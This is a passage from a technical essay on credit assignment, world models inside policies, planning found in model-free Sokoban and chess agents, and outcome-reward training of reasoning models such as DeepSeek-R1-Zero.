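Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions never enlarges the set of equivalent models, and that with enough of them only the true model is left. With m independent policies and k independent functions, the set has at most |S|·(|S||A| − mk) dimensions, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 360 free transition probabilities. If the policies cover all four actions, the bound is still 360 with one function, falls by 40 with each further function, and reaches zero with ten.

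An ordinary value function involves one policy and one reward function, so it says little about transitions. Action values for many reward functions say much more. For each state x, let one reward function pay 1 in x and nothing elsewhere. The state values for these functions form the successor representation M, and the action values are

q_x(s, a) = 1(s = x) + γ·Σ_{s′} P(s′|s, a)·M(s′, x).

M has an inverse, so anyone who has all these values can solve for every transition probability.

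A model doesn't need that much detail to be useful for search. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that a value-equivalent model can ignore parts of the environment unrelated to the task. Grimm and colleagues argue that the principle of value equivalence underlies the success of MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, which searches with a learned model. A network could therefore search internally with a model too sparse to predict what the agent will see next.

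### Inferring actions from outcomes

Hindsight credit assignment learns h(a | s, outcome), the probability that the agent took action a given what happened later. By Bayes' rule,

h(a | s, outcome)/π(a | s) = P(outcome | s, a)/P(outcome | s).

So h is a backward model, but it predicts only the action, while the backward model of Chelu and colleagues also predicts the earlier state. h captures how much an action changes the chance of an outcome, but not how common the outcome is. For an apple, h is ½ for taking the key whether apples turn up half the time or nine times out of ten. A return predictor has to capture that rate, P(outcome | s), which would also be needed to turn h into a forward model.

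An agent could use h to choose actions. To get the reward of 10, it could compare h/π for taking the key with h/π for leaving it, and then take the key, without working out the steps in between. Hindsight credit assignment, however, uses h only after the agent has acted, to weight rewards.

### Demski's argument and plain policy gradients

In 2019, Demski argued in *The Credit Assignment Problem* that learning to act always requires a model of some kind, even in algorithms called model-free. A learner that makes a prediction later receives the right answer and can move towards it, but a learner that acts receives only a reward. The reward doesn't show which actions earned it or what other actions would have brought. Demski concludes that the learner has to get its direction of improvement from something that learns by predicting, such as the critic in actor-critic methods. His example is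 a company deciding whom to fire. Profit alone doesn't help much, but the company also understands how production affects quality and how quality affects sales. He labels this part of the essay conjecture.

Plain policy gradients are a good test of the argument. After an episode with return G, the simplest version changes the policy's weights in proportion to G·Σ_t ∇log π(a_t|s_t). The gradient of the expected return is the average of G·∇log P(episode), and for a given starting state

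log P(episode) = Σ_t log π(a_t|s_t) + Σ_t log P(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t).

The weights affect only the policy's part of this sum, so the transition probabilities drop out of the gradient. The learner follows the gradient on average without knowing those probabilities or predicting anything.

It does so very slowly. For the single-weight policy from the previous section, which takes the key half the time, the average update is 2.5, but typical single updates are around +125 or −120. The average therefore takes 9,700 episodes to reach two standard errors. The 96 episodes from the earlier calculation are enough only if the learner subtracts its average return of 245 from each return. That average is about the simplest prediction a learner can make, and it contains no information about where actions lead.

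Demski's argument that credit assignment requires a model therefore fails, at least if a model means knowledge of transitions, but it explains well why learners benefit from making predictions. He grants that policy gradients work, but suspects that they depend on the agent getting into the same situations repeatedly, and he counts such assumptions as models in a loose sense. In the key example, the programmer satisfies this assumption by restarting the episode. Demski also accepts evolution as an exception, because reproductive success acts on genomes directly.

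### Policies that can pursue many goals

Even if training needs no world model, the trained policy may contain one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that a policy must contain one if it is good at enough different goals, whatever algorithm trained it.

They assume an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. The policy is deterministic and takes a goal as an input. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as "eventually reach state s, then take action a", or a choice between several sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success has to be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can query the policy can then estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

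√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the bound is about 0.07. The bound is the same at n = 901 for an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate.

The extraction procedure infers transition probabilities from the agent's choices. To estimate the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, the experimenter tells the agent to return to s and take a ten times. The agent's first move commits it to reaching s′ either at most r times or more than r times, and the experimenter varies r. If the true probability is 0.3, the chance of at most two successes is 38 percent, and the chance of at most three is 65 percent. A perfect agent therefore chooses "more than r" up to r = 2 and switches at r = 3, which gives an estimate of three out of ten, or 0.3. A less competent agent may switch too early or too late, but longer series of trials reduce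 the error.

In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues' agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The extracted models still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem doesn't cover agents that only have to bring about the right next state. Richens and colleagues prove that no useful bounds on the transition probabilities can be derived from such an agent's policy, even a perfect one. Imperfect agents, and agents that handle only limited goals, can also lack a model of rare transitions.

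Agents trained on a single reward function, like those in the RUDDER experiments, also fall outside it. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) found that the optimal policy for one reward function reveals exactly |S|·log₂|A| bits about the environment if all transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 20 bits, just enough to write down one action for each state, while the environment has 360 unknown probabilities.

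*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to policies that act partly at random, provided δ is below ½, and to environments where the agent doesn't see the full state. The goals still refer to the hidden states, so the agent can achieve a goal without noticing. The result would fail if the goals referred to what the agent observes, and Cifuentes warns that it might also fail if the agent were penalized for taking longer. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that without a guarantee that the agent is competent, a different model can account for the same policy.

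"Contain" also has a weak sense here, since Richens and colleagues say that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. For example, the bets on one transition have eleven possible values of r, and a table of eleven answers encodes the 0.3 but can't simulate anything. *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes a similar point about an earlier theorem on causal models, which doesn't establish whether the agent represents the model internally at all. No network could store a table for every long goal, so one that handled them all would presumably compute its answers, but the theorem from Richens and colleagues doesn't show how.

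### Looking for the state inside the network

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose that a network's internal activity contains a world model if a simple function, usually a linear one, can compute a simplified state of the world from it. The model is "learned" if no equally simple function can compute the same state from the network's input, and "emergent" if none can compute it from the output. It is "causal" if it helps determine the output, which researchers can test by changing the model. By their criteria, good performance alone isn't evidence of a world model. In one of their examples, a program that looks up tic-tac-toe positions in a table of move sequences is always right but has no model of the game. The table of bets also meets Richens and colleagues' criteria but not these.

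Suppose a linear function can tell from the activity of RUDDER's LSTM at step 50 whether the agent has the key. This representation of the key would be emergent, because the same prediction of 250 could result from having the key and few apples or from having no key and more apples. It would be causal if editing the activity to add or remove the key changed the prediction by 10. But it wouldn't be learned, because the input at step 3 already shows whether the agent has the key. A network that worked out an agent's position from a list of turns and forward steps would be a stronger example, since the effect of each forward step depends on all the turns before it.

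These criteria concern only the state of the world. Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to future work, so a network could meet all the criteria without representing what any action does.

### Explanations from a language model

Other methods use knowledge of the world explicitly. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, 2026) introduces Explanatory World Models, in which a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads the record of an episode, lists the earlier events that explain each outcome and assigns each event a weight. The program discards weak links, scales the remaining weights to add up to 1 and divides the reward in those proportions. It can then do the same for the events the model cited.

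In one episode of Crafter, a Minecraft-like survival game, the agent received 4 points at the end. Without changing the total, the program first moved these points to collecting wood, making a wooden sword and collecting stone, and then moved some of them further back, to placing a table and making a pickaxe, which had made those achievements possible.

When all rewards in Crafter came at the end of the episode, plain PPO hardly did better than random play. With episodes of up to 1,000 steps, Explanatory World Models reached about twice the return of LaRe, another method that uses a language model. Much of the advantage over PPO probably comes from the crafting knowledge already in the language model, which PPO had to learn by trial and error.

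The explanations don't depend on how much an outcome is worth, so if a programmer makes stone more valuable, the program can reuse them to redistribute the new rewards. A stored value function doesn't allow this. One version of the prompt has the language model test whether an outcome would have been less expected without an earlier event, but Corcoll and colleagues use the model to explain events that have already happened, not to simulate what comes next.

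### When the policy can use the model

In Crafter, the policy is a separate recurrent network that receives only the redistributed rewards. The language model may encode that a pickaxe requires a table, but this information affects the policy only by making it more likely to place tables. The policy can't query the language model while acting, so it can't use that information to compare plans. Policies trained with RUDDER's LSTM or with h have the same limitation.

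That changes if the program consults the predictor at decision time. Corcoll and colleagues did something close to this with a simulated video service, where users leave if the recommendations become too repetitive. They used the explanations to derive a rule for which videos drive users away, and blocked those videos. The average return rose from 3.8 to 6.7, and to 13.2 when the rule used the whole viewing history. With the simulator's true rule, it was 15.7. The rule affects every recommendation, but it only filters videos and doesn't search.

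The policy can also get access to what the predictor learns by sharing parameters with it. In many actor-critic networks, the same layers feed both the value estimate and the choice of action, so whatever these layers learn for prediction is available to the policy. The agent in temporal value transport shares its memory between the two in the same way. The policy may still not use what is available. Li and colleagues describe a hypothetical network in which one part of the activity contains a world model but the output depends entirely on another part.

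A policy kept separate from the predictor can't search with the predictor's model, but it can still learn its own. Richens and colleagues proved that it must learn one if it becomes good at enough goals that take many steps, and researchers have found knowledge of transitions even in model-free agents trained only to solve Sokoban puzzles.

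## Planning found inside model-free agents, from 2019

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used the game to test whether an agent without a world model or built-in search could learn to plan.

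Each Sokoban level had four boxes and four targets on a ten-by-ten grid with walls around the edge. The agent trained on up to 900,000 levels and then had to solve new ones. Sokoban is therefore a decision problem like the maze whose walls change every episode, because any penalty for a bad push comes after the box is stuck.

The agent's network is a DRC, short for deep repeated ConvLSTM. Like RUDDER's LSTM, a ConvLSTM is a recurrent network with memory cells, but each of its layers stores a separate set of numbers for every square of the board and updates them using those of the neighbouring squares. DRC(3,3) has three layers and runs them all three times before each move. Its memory carries over to the next move, so it can spread a longer computation over several moves. The network outputs move probabilities and a value estimate, and its designers did not build in any component for predicting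 the next state or listing possible moves.

### Rewards and credit in Sokoban

Two other groups trained their own DRC(3,3) networks to study their internal workings. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, mostly at FAR AI, published *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), and Bush, Chung and colleagues published *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). All three projects used similar rewards and main training settings.

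| | Guez and colleagues | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing the level | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Pushing a box onto a target | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Pushing a box off a target | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Each step | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.1 |
| Discount factor γ | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| λ | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.5 |
| Steps of training | up to 2 billion | 250 million | 2 billion |

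Every box earns a reward as soon as it reaches a target, so there is less reason to suspect that the agents learned to plan to make up for poor guidance than if the only reward had come at the end of a level. All three groups also used V-trace, a form of the λ-return that corrects for slightly outdated data. They trained on stretches of 20 steps, using the value estimate in place of the rewards after each stretch. With γ = λ = 0.97, a TD error 20 steps after a move still counts towards that move with a weight of (0.97 × 0.97)^20, or about 0.30. With λ = 0.5, the weight is about half a millionth, so credit has to reach the move through the value estimates. This is possible because the agent sees the whole board and can learn that a board with a box in a corner has a low value.

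Any planning in these agents therefore arose in training that already used intermediate rewards and multi-step credit assignment to handle the delay. These methods don't solve the problem of choosing the right moves, and the intermediate rewards may even make it harder. An agent earns 1 for pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target even if that box then blocks the other three. To avoid this on a new level, the agent has to recognize beforehand that the push will block them.

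### Extra time to think

Guez and colleagues tested for planning by measuring agents' behaviour. DRC(3,3) solved 99 percent of new levels after a billion steps of training. I2A, an agent with a learned world model and a built-in way to simulate futures with it, solved 84 percent in the same set-up. The researchers then held trained agents still for up to ten steps at the start of each level, to give the networks more time to compute on the same picture. On harder levels, chosen because a weaker DRC had failed each one ten times, the extra computation raised the success rate by about 5 percent.

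The network does better with more time, as a chess engine does, but this doesn't prove that it searches. Its memory might just need a few steps to settle. Behaviour was also ambiguous in the two-step task, where networks that probably only kept a count looked like planners.

Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar gain of 4.7 percent from six thinking steps, and traced much of it to when the agent placed its first box. On the levels that the agent solved only with thinking time, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time. Thinking steps also helped more on levels with longer solutions. The gain didn't correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine, so the network probably computes something different from A*.

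### A plan fifty moves long

To find out what changes during the thinking steps, Taufeeque and colleagues used linear probes, simple functions trained to read a particular fact from a network's activity. Their most successful probe predicted whether, and in which direction, the agent would later push a box off each square. Together, these predictions form a map of arrows from boxes to targets. The probe correctly predicted at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps before they happened. With more thinking steps, the map covered longer routes and better matched the agent's later moves.

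A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also edited the network's activity to turn an arrow in another direction. In about 24,000 test cases, the box followed the new arrow 49 percent of the time. Edits that would have led to an obvious dead end often had no effect. The success rate was 82.5 percent when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if at least one worked without causing such a dead end. The agent thus has a plan in its memory and acts on it.

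The agent also makes time to improve this plan by sometimes walking in a circle, returning to where it started without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing and recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, most of them starting in the first five steps. At the start of a cycle, the probe's predictions were worse than at comparable moments without one, but they then improved about 60 percent faster per step. Forcing the agent to take six thinking steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then made the same moves it had made after the cycle for at least 30 steps in at least 60 percent of levels.

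They also retrained the agent with an action that does nothing and carries a smaller penalty than a move. As the penalty for waiting fell from 0.1 to 0.05, the agent waited more and paced less, while the total time spent on both stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that most pacing is a learned way to get computing time, though a few cycles may be accidents.

### Searching from both ends

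At about the same time, Bush and colleagues reached similar conclusions with a second agent, which solved 97.3 percent of new levels. The two projects weren't fully independent, since they shared an author and the FAR AI group adapted part of its probe design from the other. Bush and colleagues' probes had only 160 parameters and read the activity for one square at a time. Besides the pushes, they predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square. Much larger probes trained to predict the agent's actions up to ten steps ahead barely did better than probes given only the board. The agent apparently stores its plan as a map of moves on the board rather than as a list of actions such as "left, left, up".

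Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short route. When they added the probes' vectors to one layer, the agent walked the long route and finished the level in 90 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the layer. For boxes, the rate was 56 to 81 percent. With random vectors of similar size, the rates were 28 to 34 percent in the walking levels and 4 to 32 percent in the box levels.

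The arrows grew step by step, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, with several routes growing at once. Bush and colleagues compare this to parallel bidirectional search. In some levels, the network first drew a direct route, then replaced it with a longer one when the direct route turned out to be blocked. These are selected examples, so the evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker than the evidence from the edits that its plans guide its behaviour. The researchers also examined the agent after every million training steps for the first 50 million, and found that it gained more from thinking steps when the probes could read its plan more accurately.

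### A transition model in the weights

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account so far, based on the weights of the 2024 network. The network's three layers have 96 channels in total, each holding one number per square. The researchers inspected every channel and identified 59 path channels that store planned movements. For example, a strong value at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box right from that square. Some channels hold moves for the next few steps and others hold later ones, so the plan can include two boxes passing through the same square at different times.

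To test these labels, the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percentage points. Erasing the other 37 channels the same way lowered it by 10.5 points, while erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3. The researchers couldn't interpret 21 of the channels.

The network builds a plan by repeatedly applying small grids of weights called kernels. First, weights that respond to the picture put short pieces of route next to boxes and targets. Plan-extension kernels then copy each channel's activity to the next square in the direction that channel represents, and weaker kernels let a route turn a corner. The weights have to encode that pushing a box right moves it one square to the right, which is part of a transition model. Walls and other obstacles add negative values, which the plan-extension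 kernels carry back along a route, erasing its last few steps. This form of backtracking lets another route grow. When two routes compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

This resembles value iteration inside the network at decision time. Each sweep of value iteration on a grid carries value one square further from the target, and each pass through the network's kernels similarly extends a route by a few squares. But the path channels don't store discounted rewards, and a long route isn't weaker than a short one. The network usually chooses the shorter route only because its two ends meet first, so the researchers could make it take the longer one by interfering with which ends met first.

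The 2025 paper concludes that the network is a mesa-optimizer and that its internal values differ harmlessly from the reward it was trained on. The 2024 paper had concluded, with low confidence, that the same network does not search, because the researchers found no evaluation of complete plans. These conclusions conflict less than they appear to. If search means generating candidate action sequences and comparing them, the network does so in a limited way, through competition between pieces of route. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer also requires an explicitly represented objective. The closest thing this network has is the positive activity that spreads from the targets, and whether that is enough is debatable.

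### Why a pause needs credit

Pacing brings an immediate penalty and a delayed reward, which comes only if the agent later solves a level that it would otherwise have spoiled. A learner therefore has to assign credit to pacing, as it does to taking a key.

Suppose a level takes 30 moves, each step gives a reward of −0.1, γ is 0.97, and the only other reward is 10 at the end. The discounted return is 2.14 for solving the level without a pause, 1.81 for solving it after a two-step pause, and −3.25 for failing for 120 steps. If the agent would otherwise solve the level half the time, the pause increases the expected return if it raises the chance of solving the level to a little over 53 percent.

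Learning this from complete returns is slow. If the pause raises the chance of success from 50 to 60 percent, it adds 0.34 to the average return, but the return from a single episode differs by about 5 between success and failure. To separate the two averages by two standard errors, the agent needs about 450 episodes each with and without the pause. The task with the key hidden among apples required only 48 episodes per choice.

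A value function could make this much faster. The DRC computes its value estimate from the same memory that holds the plan, and the 2025 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues suggests that it probably does so by counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, the estimate rises as soon as the routes fill in, and the resulting TD error can reinforce the pause within a step or two. Better credit assignment would then help train a planner by reinforcing useful planning sooner.

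The computation during a pause also has to improve, which requires a second kind of credit. Training sends gradients back through up to 20 steps of memory, or 60 runs of the three layers. These gradients can strengthen a kernel that extended a route several steps before the agent used that route. Without them, training might teach the agent to pause but not what to compute while it waits. Both kinds of credit also matter when a language model writes at length before it answers (see the next section).

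Discounting also limits how much an agent can gain by thinking. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 10 that is 30 steps away has a discounted value of about 0.00000001, so pausing to plan for it could not increase the return by as much as 0.1. A learner with such a short horizon has little reason to plan that far ahead, however well it assigns credit.

### Architecture, difficulty and variety

Credit assignment alone doesn't produce a planner. Guez and colleagues trained an ordinary LSTM, whose memory isn't laid out like the board, with the same rewards and algorithm as the DRC. A three-layer version solved 74 percent of new levels, and a one-layer version did no better with thinking steps. The DRC's design suits Sokoban well because each push and each memory update affects only neighbouring squares.

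The design isn't strictly necessary, though. Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of similar plans in a ResNet, which has no memory between moves and seemed to refine its plan from layer to layer. They also found hints of plans up to 16 steps long in a DRC trained on a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in a general environment.

Thinking steps help more on harder puzzles. In the 2024 experiments, most of their benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. After about 200 million, the benefit levelled off on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the agent was getting better at judging when to think. It may also have solved more of the medium levels with stored responses, as Hubinger and colleagues' account of precomputed heuristics would suggest.

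In Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, variety favours search, but the evidence for this is less clear. Guez and colleagues trained agents on 1,000, 10,000 or 900,000 levels. When trained on 10,000, DRC(3,3) did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, while a smaller DRC did 33.5 points worse. Agents trained on only 1,000 levels solved a smaller share even of those levels, perhaps because they had too few easy ones to start from. Variety may therefore help a planner start learning as well as make memorizing useless. But Guez and colleagues didn't report whether agents trained on fewer levels gained less from thinking steps.

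### Foraging agents and a chess network

In 2025, Riley Simmons-Edler and colleagues looked for planning beyond small puzzles. They studied model-free recurrent agents in ForageWorld, a simulated landscape with predators and patches of food that run out. They analysed behaviour and network activity much as neuroscientists do with animals, and reported that the agents showed structured, planning-like behaviour without a dedicated memory module or world model. This extends the finding to a world the agent can't see all at once. The result is weaker evidence of search than the Sokoban work, though, because an agent can return to a remembered place without comparing routes.

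In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the internal activity of Leela Chess Zero's network. In certain positions, its choice of move depended unusually strongly on activity at squares involved in later moves. Some parts of the network carried information from those squares to the squares of earlier moves. In positions where Leela identified a single best line, a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy. These results support learned lookahead along one line of play, but they don't show that the network compares several lines.

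Leela's network also learned partly by imitating a tree search, while the Sokoban agents learned only from rewards. The chess result therefore shows that training a network to imitate search can give it some lookahead.

### The objection from specialized heuristics

A sceptic can accept all the Sokoban measurements and still call the result a set of heuristics for moving boxes on a grid. The network has no general procedure for predicting the outcome of an arbitrary plan. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the 2024 network to larger boards by replacing its output layers with probes. It then solved 64 of 484 levels that were more than ten squares long and wide, some of them three to four times the area of its training levels. On simple zigzag corridors, it succeeded on boards of up to 15 by 15 squares. It failed on all larger ones, however much time it had to compute, whereas a textbook search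 algorithm wouldn't fail merely because a corridor was long.

In the 2025 paper, however, strengthening the plan-extension kernels by a factor of 1.4 let the network hold longer routes and solve a level of 40 by 40 squares. So at least some of these failures occur because plans weaken with distance, not because the network lacks a planning procedure. The procedure is specialized, but it builds routes for boards the network has never seen, which a table of stored moves couldn't do.

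The experiments provide less evidence about how the quality of credit assignment affects planning, because none of them varied it on its own. The closest comparison is between the agents of Guez and colleagues, trained with λ = 0.97, and those of Taufeeque and colleagues, trained with λ = 0.5. Thinking steps improved the performance of both by about 5 percent. But the step penalty was ten times larger for Taufeeque and colleagues' agents, and both sets of agents had a value function that could carry credit across the whole level, so the similar gains don't show that credit assignment makes no difference.

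## Search in chains of thought trained on outcome rewards, from 2025

The Sokoban agents earned a reward for every box they placed. Reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem in text before they answer, often get a reward only after thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), when a program checks their final answer. This outcome reward is typically 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each token is an action, and the state is the text so far.

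### One number for a whole answer

The best-known example comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a policy gradient method with no value function. For each question, the model writes a group of G answers, which earn rewards r_1 to r_G. The advantage of answer i is

A_i = [ r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G) ] / std(r_1, …, r_G).

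For each answer o_i to a question q, training then tries to raise

min( ρ_i·A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A_i ) − β·D_KL.

Here ρ_i is the answer's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clipping discourages large changes in a single update, and the last term keeps the model close to a reference copy. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the first update is proportional to

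A_i·Σ_t ∇log π(token t | question and earlier tokens).

A_i doesn't depend on t, so every token in an answer gets the same credit.

In the puzzle game Countdown, the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, give the example of making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Suppose a model writes four answers, each using every number once, and only one reaches 32. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433.

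| Answer | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|
| 30 + 4 − 3 − 25 = 6, which is wrong. Start again: (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32 | 1 | 1.73 |
| 30 − 25 + 3 = 8, and 8 + 4 = 12 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 30 + 3 + 4 − 25 = 12 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 25 × 4 − 30 − 3 = 67 | 0 | −0.58 |

The failed attempt at the start of the first answer gets as much credit as the solution. The second answer starts with the same correct steps as that solution, but training on it makes those steps less likely. If all four answers had been wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would have learned nothing from the group.

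Except for the division by the standard deviation, this is the same policy gradient with an average subtracted that needed 96 episodes to learn about the key. Leaving out the subtraction is almost the only way to assign credit more crudely.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Guo and colleagues started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters trained only to predict text. They trained it further on problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model received one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and its answer between the required markers. Neither reward depended on how it reasoned. At each of 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers.

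On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. It reached 86.7 percent when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers. The average answer grew steadily longer during training, and the model came to use hundreds to thousands of tokens on a problem. Length and accuracy both jumped at step 8,200, when the researchers raised the limit on an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Guo and colleagues also report that the model reflected on its work more often and tried more alternatives, and that its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly at one point in training.

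Finer credit assignment did not obviously help. In a test on mathematics problems with a smaller model, Guo and colleagues compared GRPO with PPO, which uses a value function and a λ parameter as in TD(λ). PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when λ was 0.95 and almost as well when λ was 1. With λ = 0.95 and no discounting, a TD error 100 tokens later has a weight of only 0.6 percent, so credit over longer distances depends on the value estimates. Guo and colleagues argue that these estimates are hard to learn because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. More backtracking makes the final reward harder to predict from an unfinished answer.

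Reasoning models have since improved a lot, but we can't tell from their scores how training assigned credit. Smaller models that researchers can retrain under different conditions are therefore better evidence about what causes search.

### What the base model already does

A rough calculation shows that training with uniform credit can reinforce a useful habit, but only if the habit is already reasonably common. Suppose answers in which the model checks its work are right 30 percent of the time and other answers 20 percent of the time. If one answer in 20 contains a check, the difference reaches two standard errors after about 1,700 answers, which is less than four steps of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training. If only one in 100,000 does, it takes about 8.4 million answers, more than the whole run produced.

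Gandhi and colleagues trained two language models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown, using PPO and the same reward for 250 steps. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60 percent and Llama about 30. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became longer and more accurate as it began to check its work and backtrack more. Before this training, Qwen already checked its work, backtracked, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama. Even a Llama model with 70 billion parameters rarely backtracked.

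The researchers then trained Llama to imitate sample solutions that another language model had written, and repeated the reinforcement learning. With samples that included backtracking, Llama matched or beat Qwen. Samples with the right habits but wrong final answers worked equally well, so Llama can't have gained merely by copying correct solutions. Longer answers weren't enough either, since samples of the same length that contained only placeholder text left Llama at 30 to 35 percent. In another experiment, Gandhi and colleagues gave Llama extra pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text rich in these habits, and it again caught up with Qwen. The same amount of text with few such habits helped little.

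After Llama had learned all four habits from the samples, reinforcement learning made it check and backtrack more, but set fewer subgoals and work backwards less. Late in its training, Qwen stopped writing comments such as that a product was too high, and tried one combination after another until it found the right one. It still had to recognize the right combination, so part of the checking had probably moved from the text into the network's internal computation.

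Zichen Liu and colleagues also reported in 2025 that several base models, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, wrote remarks like "wait, let me check" before any reinforcement learning, though these remarks often didn't lead to a correct answer. They attributed some of the growth in answer length during training to the usual implementation of GRPO, which divides an answer's credit by its length. A long wrong answer therefore loses less credit per token than a short one, so longer answers are weak evidence of more search. Yang Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better than their base models with one attempt at each problem, but that the base models solved at least as many problems with hundreds of attempts at each.

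Guo and colleagues write that DeepSeek-V3-Base's pretraining data contained a significant amount of reasoning. The data also included web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek did not add these on purpose. The "Zero" in DeepSeek-R1-Zero therefore means only that the model had no separate training on sample solutions. Its backtracking very likely began in pretraining, and the outcome reward made it more frequent and more useful.

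### How much backtracking to demonstrate

To study how much backtracking a model may need to start with, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on eight kinds of puzzle in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*. With reinforcement learning alone, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct mostly learned to write solutions without backtracking. In Countdown it did backtrack, but it often redid the whole calculation instead of finding the mistake. In Sudoku its average reward stayed at 0.1, the reward for a wrong answer in the right format.

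For three of the puzzles, the researchers wrote programs that produced sample solutions with a chosen number of wrong turns, each followed by a return to the last correct step. They first trained the model to imitate these solutions, then trained it on outcome rewards. The table gives its final accuracy in percent, with the number of wrong turns per solution in brackets.

| Puzzle | None | Low | Medium | High |
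|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc-1D (transforming a row of cells) | 90.1 | 86.9 (1) | 86.1 (2) | 84.8 (3) |
| Countdown | 38.9 | 69.7 (1) | 60.8 (2) | 32.4 (3) |
| Sudoku | 14.4 | 0.0 (1) | 28.9 (5) | 0.0 (10) |

Cai and colleagues conclude that harder puzzles need more backtracking in the samples. The two zeros for Sudoku look more like failed training runs than a real effect of one or ten wrong turns. Two other models, a larger Qwen and a Llama, had no such zeros, and both did better at Sudoku with any amount of backtracking than with none. Samples without wrong turns also helped a lot, since the model had solved no Sudoku puzzles before. Too much backtracking may hurt because showing the model how to recover from a mistake also shows it how to make one.

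### A proof about following a chain

These experiments don't explain how a reward at the end can teach a procedure of many steps. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (January 2026) prove in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* that it can do so in a simple task. The model sees the links of two separate chains of n points each, listed in any order. It also gets a starting point on one chain and has to name that chain's last point. It may write other points first, and it earns a reward of 1 if the first endpoint it writes is the right one.

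They first prove, under a standard conjecture of complexity theory, that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can always give the right answer immediately once the chains are long enough. A single layer is enough if the model writes out the points one by one. But the reward doesn't require an efficient route, so a model that moves back and forth along the right chain for a very long time can also score close to 1.

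Training still leads to the efficient route if enough of the examples are easy. Let c be the share of examples that start within a fixed distance of the end, and let ε be the acceptable chance of a wrong step. The model learns to step forward in time of order n²/(c·ε²), and can then do so from any starting point. If every example starts more than a fixed fraction of n away from the end, the model hardly changes for a time that grows exponentially with n.

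A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the model has a 10 percent chance at each step of jumping to a random place, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. From m steps away, it succeeds with probability ½ + ½·0.9^m, which is 86 percent for m = 3 and 50.001 percent for m = 100. From far away, stepping forward slightly more often barely changes the chance of reward. The apples made it hard to learn about the key in a similar way, but here the noise comes from the model's own later mistakes.

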